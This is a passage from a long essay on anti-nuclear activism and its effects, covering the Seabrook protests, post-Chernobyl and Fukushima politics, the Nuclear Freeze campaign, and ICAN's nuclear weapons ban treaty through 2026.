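Arguments about cost appealed to more people than arguments about safety. In 1978 voters replaced Thomson with Hugh Gallen, a Democrat. According to Alpert's *Clamshell Alliance* (NH Radical History), Gallen won largely because he opposed the utility's plan to raise electricity rates to pay for the reactors.

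### Why the same protest worked differently in different states

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He asked how open each political system was to new demands, which depends on factors such as the number of parties, the independence of the legislature and interest groups' access to ministries. He also asked how well each state could carry out its own plans, which depends on how centralised it is, how much it controls the industry and how independent its courts are.

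| Country | Open to new demands | Able to carry out plans | Expected tactics | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Lobbying, petitions, elections | Substantial policy change |
| United States | Yes | No | Hearings, lawsuits, lobbying | Access, then stalemate |
| France | No | Yes | Confrontation | Little change |
| West Germany | No | No | Confrontation | Stalemate, and pressure for new parties |

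The scheme explains much of what happened in France and West Germany. French protesters fought the police because no ministry would listen, and they lost because the state controlled the reactor builder. West German ministries would not listen either, but the federal system and the courts gave protesters ways to slow construction, and many of them later helped found the Green Party. Seabrook fits less well, since the Clamshell Alliance chose confrontation in a country where Kitschelt expected lobbying and lawsuits. Most American opponents did use hearings and lawsuits, though, and the Alliance grew out of frustration with those methods.

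Classifying countries as open or closed is the harder problem. Kolb built an index of openness from features such as federalism, referendums and judicial review. It ranks West Germany among the four most open of the eighteen countries and Sweden as fairly closed. A country's classification depends heavily on whether a strong court counts as a way into the political system or as a limit on the state's ability to carry out policy.

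Kolb then estimated the share of each country's planned reactors that protest had blocked or shut down. Conflict among politicians predicted this share best, while the size of the movement did not predict it. Movements also did much better in the four countries that had no reactors yet (Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway), because those governments had little money to lose by changing their minds. Openness mattered only among the other fourteen countries. With only eighteen countries, and many of these factors occurring together, Kolb cannot fully separate their effects.

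Austria shows how much a split among political elites can matter. The country had finished its first reactor, at Zwentendorf, when the ruling Social Democrats called a referendum in 1978 that they expected to win. Public opinion leaned towards nuclear power, and the protest movement was only moderately strong. The conservative party officially took no side, but its chairman and most of its other leaders argued for a no vote. The no side won by 50.47 per cent to 49.53, a result Kolb calls "sort of an accident", and the plant never opened.

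### Protest, money and the American cancellations

American leaders had once talked of building 1,000 reactors by the end of the century, but utilities cancelled most of those still on order. Tom Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the Boston Globe that the anti-nuclear movement played a large part (*Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated*, 2017). Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, argues that changes in financial and energy markets in the early 1970s had already weakened the industry, and that politicians then gave protesters a visible target by coming to its defence. This would make the Seabrook protest a result of the industry's decline.

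A rough comparison of Britain with West Germany shows that nuclear programmes could shrink without much help from protesters. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, compare the share of electricity that eight countries planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they got by 1988. Britain reached 44 per cent of its plan with a very weak movement and an industry that created its own delays, while West Germany reached 72 per cent with a very strong movement.

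Seabrook's costs show why dividing the credit is difficult. In 1972 the utility planned two reactors for $973 million. By 1990 it had one, which cost $6.5 billion (Sun Journal, 2007). It had cancelled the other and gone bankrupt. The occupations hardly delayed construction, but the finished reactor went without a full licence from 1986 to 1990 because of doubts that the area could be evacuated in an accident. Each year of waiting added interest to the debt.

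Construction delays add more to a reactor's cost when interest rates are high. A utility that borrows $1 billion at the start of a project and repays nothing until the plant opens will owe $1.42 billion after six years at 6 per cent interest. It will owe $2.01 billion if the work takes twelve years at the same rate, $1.97 billion if it takes six years at 12 per cent, and $3.90 billion if it takes twelve years at 12 per cent. The delay and the higher rate each add a little under $0.6 billion alone, but together they add about $2.5 billion, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. American interest rates reached double figures at the end of the 1970s, just as safety rules were tightening and construction was slowing.

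Protesters caused some of the slowdown. Kolb cites a 1981 German estimate that court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements raised the cost of nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour. Regulators would have tightened some of those rules anyway, so the increase overstates the movement's effect. Slower growth in demand explains the rest of the slowdown, because a utility that no longer needs a plant has no reason to pay for delays. Markets would probably have stopped many American reactors without any protest, while lawsuits, hearings and political opposition made the marginal ones unaffordable. The site occupations mattered mainly because they recruited people and made the issue famous.

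### Three accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and protest around the plant increased sharply. But the accident did little to help the Clamshell Alliance, which was falling apart. The faction that wanted to cut the fences used the accident to call for a new occupation, and the argument over that call completed the split.

The Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 is a better test of trigger events because it affected many countries at once. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in four of them. Protests surged in Germany, Switzerland had a few large demonstrations, France had only slightly more protests with no significant rise in turnout, and the Netherlands had no change. Radiation levels do not explain the pattern, since they reached 400 times the normal level in some parts of France. On the German side of one Rhine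 bridge, the authorities kept children off the grass and people left lettuces uneaten, while on the French side very similar lettuces were declared harmless.

The countries differed in the politics already under way. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, so the German movement had organisers, a target and a major party on its side. The French movement had collapsed after the Socialists won power in 1981 and kept the nuclear programme. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its plans for new reactors, which removed the reason to march. Koopmans and Duyvendak also found that people tended to see nuclear power as a problem where protest had already held it back, and to accept it where protest had failed.

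The same reasoning largely explains Germany's response to Fukushima. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Japanese nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half its reactors and set a date for closing the rest. It had no more reason than France to expect a tsunami. But a government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed a phase-out a decade earlier, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had angered many voters by postponing it only months before the accident. Two weeks after Fukushima, an election put the Greens at the head of the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state that contains Wyhl. Merkel could therefore return to an existing policy that opposition parties and much of the public wanted. Most other countries with reactors had no such plan and no party that could win an election on it. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors but let the existing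 ones keep running.

### Whether winning helped

Closing a reactor does not reduce the demand for electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how plants would have run if the German reactors had stayed open, and compared this with what happened. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

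In the published article, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated a lower cost of €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths. The total depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to a life. The 2019 figures imply at least $7.6 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the estimated cost but not the number of deaths.

Jarvis and colleagues find that even the largest estimates of what the phase-out saved on accidents and waste fell far short of its cost of $12 billion a year. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify the phase-out as a way to prevent a catastrophe. This conclusion is less secure than the figures for deaths from coal smoke, which happen every year, because the risk and cost of very rare disasters are hard to estimate.

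German coal burning also fell during the 2010s as wind and solar power grew. This does not refute the study, because coal would have fallen faster if Germany had kept its reactors alongside the same wind and solar power. A better objection is that the anti-nuclear movement helped build political support for wind and solar, so there might have been less of both without it. That can't be tested with hourly power-plant data. The government also chose to close reactors before coal plants, and it could have done the reverse.

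The estimates do not cover reactors that utilities never built, such as the one at Wyhl. Some of those would have replaced coal, and others would have produced power that nobody needed. John Sununu, a former governor of New Hampshire who has consulted for the nuclear industry, said in 2007 that the long halt in American construction had wasted a chance at clean energy. Alpert and another Seabrook veteran, Paul Gunter, replied that spending the money on efficiency and renewables would save more energy. In the 1970s, however, few of the people occupying reactor sites had to say what should supply power in the meantime, and in Germany after 2011 much of that power came from coal.

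## The Nuclear Freeze campaign and its campus groups

In the late 1970s, opponents of nuclear weapons also kept up direct action for a year at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium triggers for bombs. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which began in 1980, asked much less of its supporters. They could sign a petition, speak at a town meeting or vote in a referendum, and by the end of 1982 about 11 million Americans had voted for its proposal. The United States never adopted a freeze, but President Ronald Reagan softened his language about nuclear war, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Scholars disagree about how much the protesters influenced either.

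### Forsberg's proposal

In January 1980 President Carter withdrew SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, from the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who had started out as a typist at a Stockholm peace research institute, had always thought the treaty was weak. She said it "essentially codified the next generation of nuclear weapons on both sides", and she wondered how anyone could get the public excited about it.

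Forsberg proposed instead that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them, and that each be able to verify that the other had stopped. Many peace groups at the time wanted the United States to act first. According to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters*, Forsberg told one coalition that if it asked for a halt by both sides, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

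Polls from 1984, which the historian Claudia Kemper cites in *More Than a FREEZE*, show why Forsberg was right. About 85 per cent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was hostile and could not be trusted, and 82 per cent opposed disarming unilaterally. Yet more than 80 per cent wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons. A mutual, verifiable halt was one of the few demands that fitted all these opinions. Supporters were also harder to dismiss as communist dupes, since the campaign made the same demand of Moscow. Forsberg thought that fear alone left people feeling helpless and that they needed a concrete first step to work for.

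The proposal appealed to Republican voters too. In November 1980, districts in western Massachusetts that voted for Reagan also approved the freeze by large margins. The proposal's limited aim made it easy for some people to accept, but put off some activists. In *Framing Matters*, an activist who went to jail for protests at a weapons laboratory recalls distrusting a campaign that seemed more interested in halting the arms race than in abolishing nuclear weapons.

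### Town meetings, a march and ten states

The campaign originally planned to build support in towns and congressional districts before going to Washington. By the end of 1982, 446 New England town meetings, 275 city governments and 12 state legislatures had passed freeze resolutions. Quakers and other religious groups had distributed Forsberg's call from the start, and trade unions and professional associations endorsed it.

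On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park. The 2026 "Freeze AI" campaign invokes the march as a precedent. Organisers timed it to coincide with a United Nations special session on disarmament, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says the announcement of that session prompted the idea. Campaigners delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions.

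That November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Local Teach-Ins to Examine Real Solutions* (1982). A summary for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, counts ten states over the whole year, with more than 18 million people voting and 60 per cent in favour. The votes were not binding, since a state cannot negotiate with Moscow, but they showed members of Congress how much public support the freeze had.

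In California, volunteers collected more than 700,000 valid signatures for a freeze initiative, twice the number they needed. Harold Willens, a millionaire Democrat, brought the campaign money, press attention and respectability. In return, he pressed for a text with no links to other issues, so it left out moving money from weapons to social needs, one of Forsberg's long-term goals. The narrower text was probably easier to pass, but it left the campaign with little to say about why the arms race continued.

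### The House resolution

Congress took up the freeze sooner than the campaign had planned. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, backed a resolution that soon had the support of 22 senators and 150 representatives, according to Time. Forsberg had called for an immediate freeze, but the resolution asked the president to decide "when and how" to achieve one.

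The freeze resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 over the next 15 months, according to Cortright's *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024). In May 1983, after more than 40 hours of debate, the House of Representatives approved it by 278 votes to 149. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told colleagues that whether they were hawks or doves, "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". Later that month the House voted $625 million for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. The Republican-led Senate rejected the resolution.

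By Schumaker's steps, the campaign had got officials to take up its issue and then pass something resembling its policy. Cortright, who ran SANE at the time and so has a stake in how the campaign is judged, still counts the House vote as a gain. The administration's hard lobbying against the resolution made the vote bigger news, and many people took the result to mean that the government was changing course. The MX vote suggests that many representatives wanted credit for supporting a freeze without stopping any weapon.

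### Teach-ins and school groups

Students came to the campaign mostly through a programme that scientists set up. On 11 November 1981 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sponsored teach-ins on 150 campuses in 42 states. The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear 'teach-ins' held on many campuses* (1981) suggested that recent remarks by Reagan and his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, about a possible limited nuclear war in Europe had boosted the events. About 2,000 people attended at Harvard, where the speakers included a former American arms negotiator and a Soviet consul. Organisers estimated that more than 100,000 people took part nationally, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Give Peace a Chance* (1981). The Union of Concerned Scientists now says 100,000 students took part, which is probably too high because staff and local residents also came.

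College students then formed United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War (UCAM). Brandeis University's *Nuclear Disarmament (1959-1987)* traces it to a teach-in at Brandeis that drew more than 500 students and faculty. UCAM had a constitution, a steering committee, an office in Washington and a chapter as far away as Toronto. It sponsored another round of events with the Union of Concerned Scientists on 22 April 1982. *Mounting Concern Over Nuclear War Begins To Involve Nation's Schools* (DeAbreu, 1982) reported that more than 250 colleges in all 50 states had signed up.

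The November teach-ins spread from 150 campuses in 1981 to 450 in 1982 and more than 700 in 1983, according to their national coordinator in Kim (1983), *Speeches Dominate Nuke Awareness Education Week*. But the same article reports only two events during the week at Harvard, where the coordinator had struggled to find anyone to organise them. The number of campuses is a poor measure of commitment, since a college that showed one film counted the same as one that held a week of debates.

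Most of this activity was educational and made no demand of any decision-maker. In 1981 the speakers described the effects of nuclear war, and the organisers did not turn to ways of ending the arms race until 1982. Ground Zero, a Washington group that ran a national week of events in April 1982, took no position on nuclear weapons. Few campus groups of the early 1980s were as ambitious as the students who had lobbied Congress in 1962. Helen Caldicott, a doctor and one of the best-known opponents of nuclear weapons, complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Students Organize on Nukes* that college students had been "unusually sleepy on this issue". She thought the schoolchildren she met on speaking tours were more aware of the danger.

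Some of those schoolchildren started their own groups. Hannah Doress, a tenth-grader in Brookline, Massachusetts, asked her school to teach about nuclear weapons. When the school said it would if there was time, she and a classmate founded Global Responsibility and Steps to Peace, or GRASP. Five young people in Vermont began the Children's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The magazine *RAIN* (1985) reports that thirty of the campaign's members read out 2,832 letters from children opposed to the arms race outside the White House fence in October 1981, and that the campaign had more than 70 local groups in the United States and Europe by 1985. *A young Hannah Rabin was the peace movement's Greta* (Taipale, 2019) compares one of the founders, then 16, to Greta Thunberg.

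Work in schools also gave opponents something to criticize. One school system near Boston showed *The War Game*, a film that simulates a nuclear attack, to nearly all its pupils from seventh grade up, and some were badly shaken. When Oregon and several large cities later required schools to teach about peace or nuclear war, the *Commentary* article *The Scandal of Peace Education* attacked the courses and the teachers' groups behind them.

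Students provided audiences and volunteers for the Freeze, but its political influence came mainly from clergy, doctors, mayors and voters. The campus groups were most effective when they worked with those people. At Dartmouth College, for example, undergraduates ran their teach-ins through a committee that included doctors and local Quakers.

### The missiles in Europe

Young people were much more prominent in the European protests. In 1979 NATO decided to place new American missiles, the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile, in western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20s. It also offered to negotiate limits on both the American and Soviet missiles. Over the next four years millions of Europeans marched against the plan. Kemper cites the historian Dario Fazzi, who found that young protesters also wanted to challenge capitalism and militarism and to change how people used urban space.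 The American campaign had deliberately avoided such broad aims.

Protesters in London and Bonn carried placards rejecting the missiles of both sides. European groups complained that the American Freeze did not treat NATO's planned missiles as a high priority. The missiles were more urgent for Europeans because they had a delivery date and would be based near their homes. NATO began deploying them in 1983. Four years later Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both these missiles and the Soviet SS-20s. Cortright went to a conference of the West German Greens that year and found them glum, because they had failed to stop the deployment and could not see the treaty as their achievement. He told them to celebrate the treaty and claim credit for it.

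### Did protest change Reagan's policy?

The movement's best evidence of its influence is the change in what Reagan said. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had told Congress that the United States needed forces able to "prevail" in a nuclear conflict. By spring 1982 Reagan was saying on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he repeated it in his 1984 State of the Union address. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so he cannot explain the change. Randy Kehler, who coordinated the Freeze, said the Reagan who won in 1984 was "quite different from the Ronald Reagan of 1980". Kemper is more careful about Reagan's motives, which could have been conviction, worry about the polls or a wish to contain the Freeze. European governments also wanted him to sound less alarming.

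The movement also worked through Congress. The original plan was to move 200 MX missiles around 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, the Western Shoshone, taxpayers' groups and the Mormon church helped defeat this plan, and lobbyists then tried to cut the missile's funding. After the administration lost a vote on the MX late in 1982, a group of moderates, including Representative Al Gore and Senator William Cohen, offered to support the missile in return for a more flexible position in arms talks. The administration had agreed by late 1983. Disarmament groups hated the deal, although their pressure had made it possible. They kept campaigning, and in 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles.

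The INF Treaty is harder to credit to protest, but Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement "the bulk of the credit" for the breakthrough. Cortright argues that NATO ended up signing what the marchers had asked for, which was no missiles on either side. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in a 1998 book on American arms control, also found that citizens' activism had helped push governments into talks.

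On the other hand, the talks produced nothing until Gorbachev came to power. The Soviets had walked out in 1983 when the new missiles arrived, and Gorbachev made the concessions that led to a treaty. Many conservatives also credit the deployment, arguing that Moscow would have had no reason to give up its SS-20s if the marchers had stopped the NATO missiles. Reagan had proposed this trade, which he called the zero option, in 1981, before NATO had deployed any of the missiles.

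The strongest reply is that the zero option was itself a response to the peace movement. Cortright has described it as a way of co-opting the movement's demands, and many critics thought at the time that Reagan's officials had proposed it because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, NATO governments found it awkward to reject their own offer. On this reading, protest shaped the terms of the deal, the deployment gave NATO something to trade, and Gorbachev decided when it would happen. The three explanations are compatible, and none is enough alone.

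The American Freeze campaign deserves less credit for the INF Treaty than the European marchers do. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the new NATO missiles out of Europe but left the Soviet SS-20s in place, whereas the treaty removed both. *How to Save the World*, by the sociologist David Meyer, suggests a less direct link, in which Reagan returned to arms control partly in response to the movement, and this gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue the reforms that helped end the Cold War.

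### Star Wars and the moral argument

On 23 March 1983, while the House was considering the freeze, Reagan proposed a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His administration called it the Strategic Defense Initiative, and opponents called it Star Wars. The speech co-opted much of the campaign's appeal. Forsberg's supporters said it was immoral and mad to live under the threat of annihilation. Reagan now agreed, and promised a way out that did not depend on trusting the Russians.

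The timing suggests that the Freeze was one of his reasons but does not prove it, because Reagan had long disliked a strategy that left Americans defenceless, and the trouble over the MX gave his officials their own reasons to look for something new. The effect on the campaign is clearer. The freeze covered weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them, but not defensive systems, and Kemper notes that opposition to such a system was hard to fit into a popular slogan. The case against a shield was harder to explain than "stop where you are" because it depended on arguments about how the other side would respond, which most voters had never heard.

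### The fall after 1984

All the main Democratic candidates for president and the party's platform endorsed the freeze in 1984. The campaign set up a political action committee, Freeze Voter, and sent thousands of volunteers to work for Walter Mondale and congressional candidates. Mondale lost in a landslide. By the end of the year, Kemper writes, the campaign had used up its money and its volunteers.

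The alliance was also uneven. The Democrats backed a freeze but also supported the missile deployment in Europe and two new missiles, the mobile Midgetman and the submarine-launched Trident II. Weeks before the vote, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech at the United Nations and had a friendly meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, which made it hard to run against him as a warmonger. In 1980 the freeze campaign had won in districts that Reagan carried, but four years later it was on the losing side of a partisan election. The link to one party may have been hard to avoid. Heaney (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, compared party platforms with newspaper coverage of protest and found signs that Democrats responded to anti-nuclear protest while Republicans did not. His study is a draft that relies on one newspaper, so the finding is tentative.

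Meyer explains the decline differently, as a repeat of what happened after the 1963 test ban treaty. In his account, mass movements against nuclear weapons appear when experts who are losing an argument inside government turn to the public for help. They shrink when the government again seems able to manage the danger, even if it has solved little. After 1982, politicians could say they shared the marchers' aims and were pursuing them through negotiation.

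Cortright thinks people declared the movement over too early. SANE and similar groups reached their highest membership in 1986, and that August the House voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests. In *Protest and Policy in the Iraq, Nuclear Freeze and Vietnam Peace Movements* (2025), he argues that protest and conventional politics work best together. The campaign to end testing is his best example. Between 1985 and 1988, police arrested more than 13,000 people at the Nevada test site. Oregon activists persuaded Mike Kopetski, a state legislator, to join a protest there, then worked to elect him to Congress. He lost in 1988 but won in 1990. Kopetski introduced a bill to halt tests, and in 1992 Congress passed a nine-month moratorium. President George H. W. Bush opposed the moratorium but signed it because its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included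 $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, which made a halt much easier to accept, and the House had passed similar measures for years without result. But the lobbyists got that far partly because they could quickly call on hundreds of constituents in a given district, many of them recruited by the Freeze. The campaign had merged with SANE in 1987.

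### Simple remedies

Meyer compared the Freeze with the atomic scientists' campaign of the 1940s, the movement against nuclear testing and the campaign against anti-missile systems. He found that all of them drew people in by pointing to a real policy problem and "offering overly simple remedies that captured public attention". People will march for a simple demand, but once negotiations start, officials have to decide what to count, how to inspect and what to do about weapons the demand didn't cover. A mass movement is badly placed to supervise those decisions.

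He writes that a new movement would still need a remedy that people can easily understand, and leaders ready to claim much smaller results as victories. The Freeze was prepared for only part of this. Its organisers had worked out how to win a town meeting, but they had no agreed answer when Congress offered them 152 lines that committed the president to almost nothing. The smaller demands that came later, such as cutting the MX or ending the money for tests, never drew a million people to Central Park, but they did lead to laws requiring the government to stop doing something.

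## The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Freeze needed Washington and Moscow to agree, and they never did. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which started in Australia in 2007, instead asked governments without nuclear weapons to write a treaty outlawing them, even if nuclear-armed states stayed away. They adopted one in July 2017, and ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. By November 2026, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), 101 of the 197 eligible states had signed or joined the treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had.

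### A demand that nobody could veto

ICAN grew out of a doctors' movement against nuclear war. Its staff was small and young (Beatrice Fihn became director in 2014, in her early thirties), and it worked through partner organisations that also had many young campaigners.

Disarmament talks had been stuck for years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons for the time being and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All the other members promised never to acquire any. Members review progress roughly every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The permanent disarmament forum in Geneva also works by consensus, so a campaign for a ban in either place would have needed the consent of every country it wanted to disarm.

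Landmine campaigners had faced the same obstacle in the 1990s. When consensus talks produced only weak limits on mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a total ban separately. They finished it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The campaigners had talked far more about farmers and children who lost legs years after a war than about military tactics. ICAN copied both the separate negotiations and the focus on civilian victims.

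The frame changed who counted as an expert. Strategists in the nuclear-armed capitals know most about deterrence, but doctors and relief workers know more about what one bomb would do to a city's hospitals. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that nobody could give adequate help to the survivors. It was a valuable elite ally because governments trust its neutrality in wars and could not easily dismiss it as a pacifist group. People harmed by nuclear tests could also describe damage that had already happened, much as the milk campaigners of the 1950s had done. Karina Lester, whose father lost his sight after British tests in South Australia in 1953, told Democracy Now!, in *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), that "we are still feeling those impacts today".

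Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on these humanitarian effects in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. The conferences involved no negotiations, so governments could attend without committing themselves. The five original nuclear powers boycotted the first two, and the other governments got used to meeting without them. Austria pledged in Vienna to work for a legal prohibition, and more than 100 governments later endorsed the pledge.

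In 2016 the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, voted to open negotiations. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies did not take part. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that did, cast the only vote against the finished text on 7 July 2017. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

The ban treaty's early members were mostly countries that had little to change or lose by joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred them from having nuclear weapons, and few had a nuclear-armed ally to offend. This helps explain how a small organisation succeeded without a crowd like the one the Freeze drew to Central Park.

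### What the treaty requires

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. They may not host another country's weapons or help anyone do any of these things. The disarmament rules are less complete. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have 60 days to submit a plan for eliminating its weapons, according to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). But the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* notes that the treaty does not specify who would verify the disarmament. The countries that know most about dismantling warheads were absent from the negotiations, so the negotiators had little basis for settling such details.

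The ban on assistance is the part most likely to affect a member's behaviour. In April 2024 Russia fired a long-range missile at a test range it leases in Kazakhstan, which is a party to the treaty. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual review by Norwegian People's Aid to which ICAN staff contribute, says it judged Kazakhstan to be in breach because of this test. The review found no such test in 2025, and Russia has been building another range on its own territory. The treaty may have contributed to this, but Russia could have had other reasons.

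Members must also help the victims of nuclear use and testing. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they agreed on an international mechanism for victim aid but put off creating a trust fund. The countries that carried out the tests have not joined, so the members cannot oblige them to pay.

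### How a ban might affect countries that reject it

A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it, but ICAN's theory is that a ban can still weaken the support nuclear-armed states depend on. Banks and pension funds finance the companies that make the missiles. Allies host bombs, join exercises and endorse the doctrine that nuclear weapons keep them safe. If a ban made nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical weapons, some of these backers would withdraw, and the weapons would become more expensive and harder to justify at home. Students who ask universities to sell fossil fuel shares rely on much the same theory. Supporters of a treaty on advanced AI must also choose whether to wait for the countries with the leading developers or start without them.

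The landmine treaty is the main precedent, and the evidence from it is mixed. Stigma restrained the United States, which never joined but largely stopped using landmines for decades. But it did not keep Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states from moving to leave the treaty in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Armies could also do without landmines fairly easily, while nuclear weapons are much more central to state power, as Milan Rai argued of the British bomb.

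### Investors left and came back

ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, regularly count the financial institutions with significant ties to nuclear weapons producers and publish the results. The early figures supported the theory. Muñoz reported in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number had fallen by a quarter since the treaty took effect in 2021. Another report in the series profiled 109 institutions with public policies on excluding such companies, according to Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*.

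The next count, in April 2026, found 301 institutions, up from 260 (summarised in BankTrack's *New report*, 2026). Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race* puts their shares and bonds at more than $709 billion, an increase of over $195 billion, or nearly two fifths. But holdings also gain value when share prices rise, so the number of institutions, which rose by about 16 per cent, is a better measure of stigma.

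In a text reposted in Beyond Nuclear's *New Don't Bank on the Bomb*, ICAN blames record military spending and a coordinated push by arms companies and officials for more private investment. Governments have made such investment more respectable. In December 2025 the European Commission approved rules that let investments in defence companies, including some that work on nuclear weapons, count as meeting environmental and social standards. In a survey by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026), 34 per cent of fund managers allowed investments in nuclear weapons and 38 per cent prohibited stakes in companies that make them.

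The stigma is real for a large minority of investors, but it is much less clear how much of it comes from the treaty. There is no comparison group, such as investors in other controversial weapons, to separate the treaty's effect on the fall after 2021 from that of a wider trend toward ethical investment. The treaty also does not explicitly ban financing. Norwegian People's Aid thinks it rules out a controlling stake or a loan earmarked for nuclear weapons, but not the ordinary purchase of shares. The organization also finds that investment is highest in nuclear-armed states and their allies, where the treaty has no legal force.

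Losing investors might not hurt the companies much either. Several hold government contracts worth billions of dollars, and a government that wants a missile can pay whatever the financing costs.

### Allies under the umbrella

Thirty-three countries without nuclear weapons rely on a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, an arrangement known as the nuclear umbrella. A few of them opposed the treaty but still sent observers to its first two meetings. None of them came to the third, in March 2025, and Norwegian People's Aid links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. The Arms Control Association reported that Japan also stayed away, despite strong pressure at home after an organisation of atomic bomb survivors won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize.

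Norway and Sweden show how much a change in security can matter. Norway hosted the first humanitarian conference, and Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017. Sweden has since joined NATO, and both governments now vote against the treaty at the UN.

Among NATO members, Spain has come closest to joining the treaty. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez promised in 2018 to sign it, and in February 2026 he called nuclear deterrence "a roulette". ICAN's *Will Spain vote to join the TPNW* cited its own poll, in which 80 per cent of Spaniards wanted to join, and argued that nothing in NATO membership prevented it. On 22 September a parliamentary motion to join failed because Sánchez's Socialists abstained. The party said it shared the aim of disarmament but wanted to act together with Spain's NATO allies, according to Público's *La abstención del PSOE impide que el Congreso apruebe la propuesta* (2026). Six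 days before the general election of 29 November, the disarmament campaigner Carlos Umaña said he was not sure Spain would sign (Moreno Mena, 2026, *Carlos Umaña, director de la Alianza por el Desarme Nuclear*).

ICAN may be right that NATO membership does not legally bar Spain from joining the treaty, but Spain would still have to renounce protection by nuclear weapons, which NATO treats as part of its defence. Spain also owns about 4 per cent of Airbus, which owns half of the company that maintains France's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. Norwegian People's Aid considers Spain's stake incompatible with the treaty.

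### The critics' case

The simplest objection is that the ban has not removed any warheads. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. That was 144 fewer than a year earlier, but only because Russia and the United States had dismantled some retired ones. The number available for use rose for the ninth year in a row, to 9,745, from a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year the UN conference adopted the treaty. All nine countries are spending on their arsenals, and in March 2026 France announced its first increase in warheads in decades. Debate about acquiring nuclear weapons also intensified in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea.

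Older arms control is failing at the same time. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, the five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute this to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. No review has produced an agreed final document since 2010. Even the draft that failed this year no longer called for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail*.

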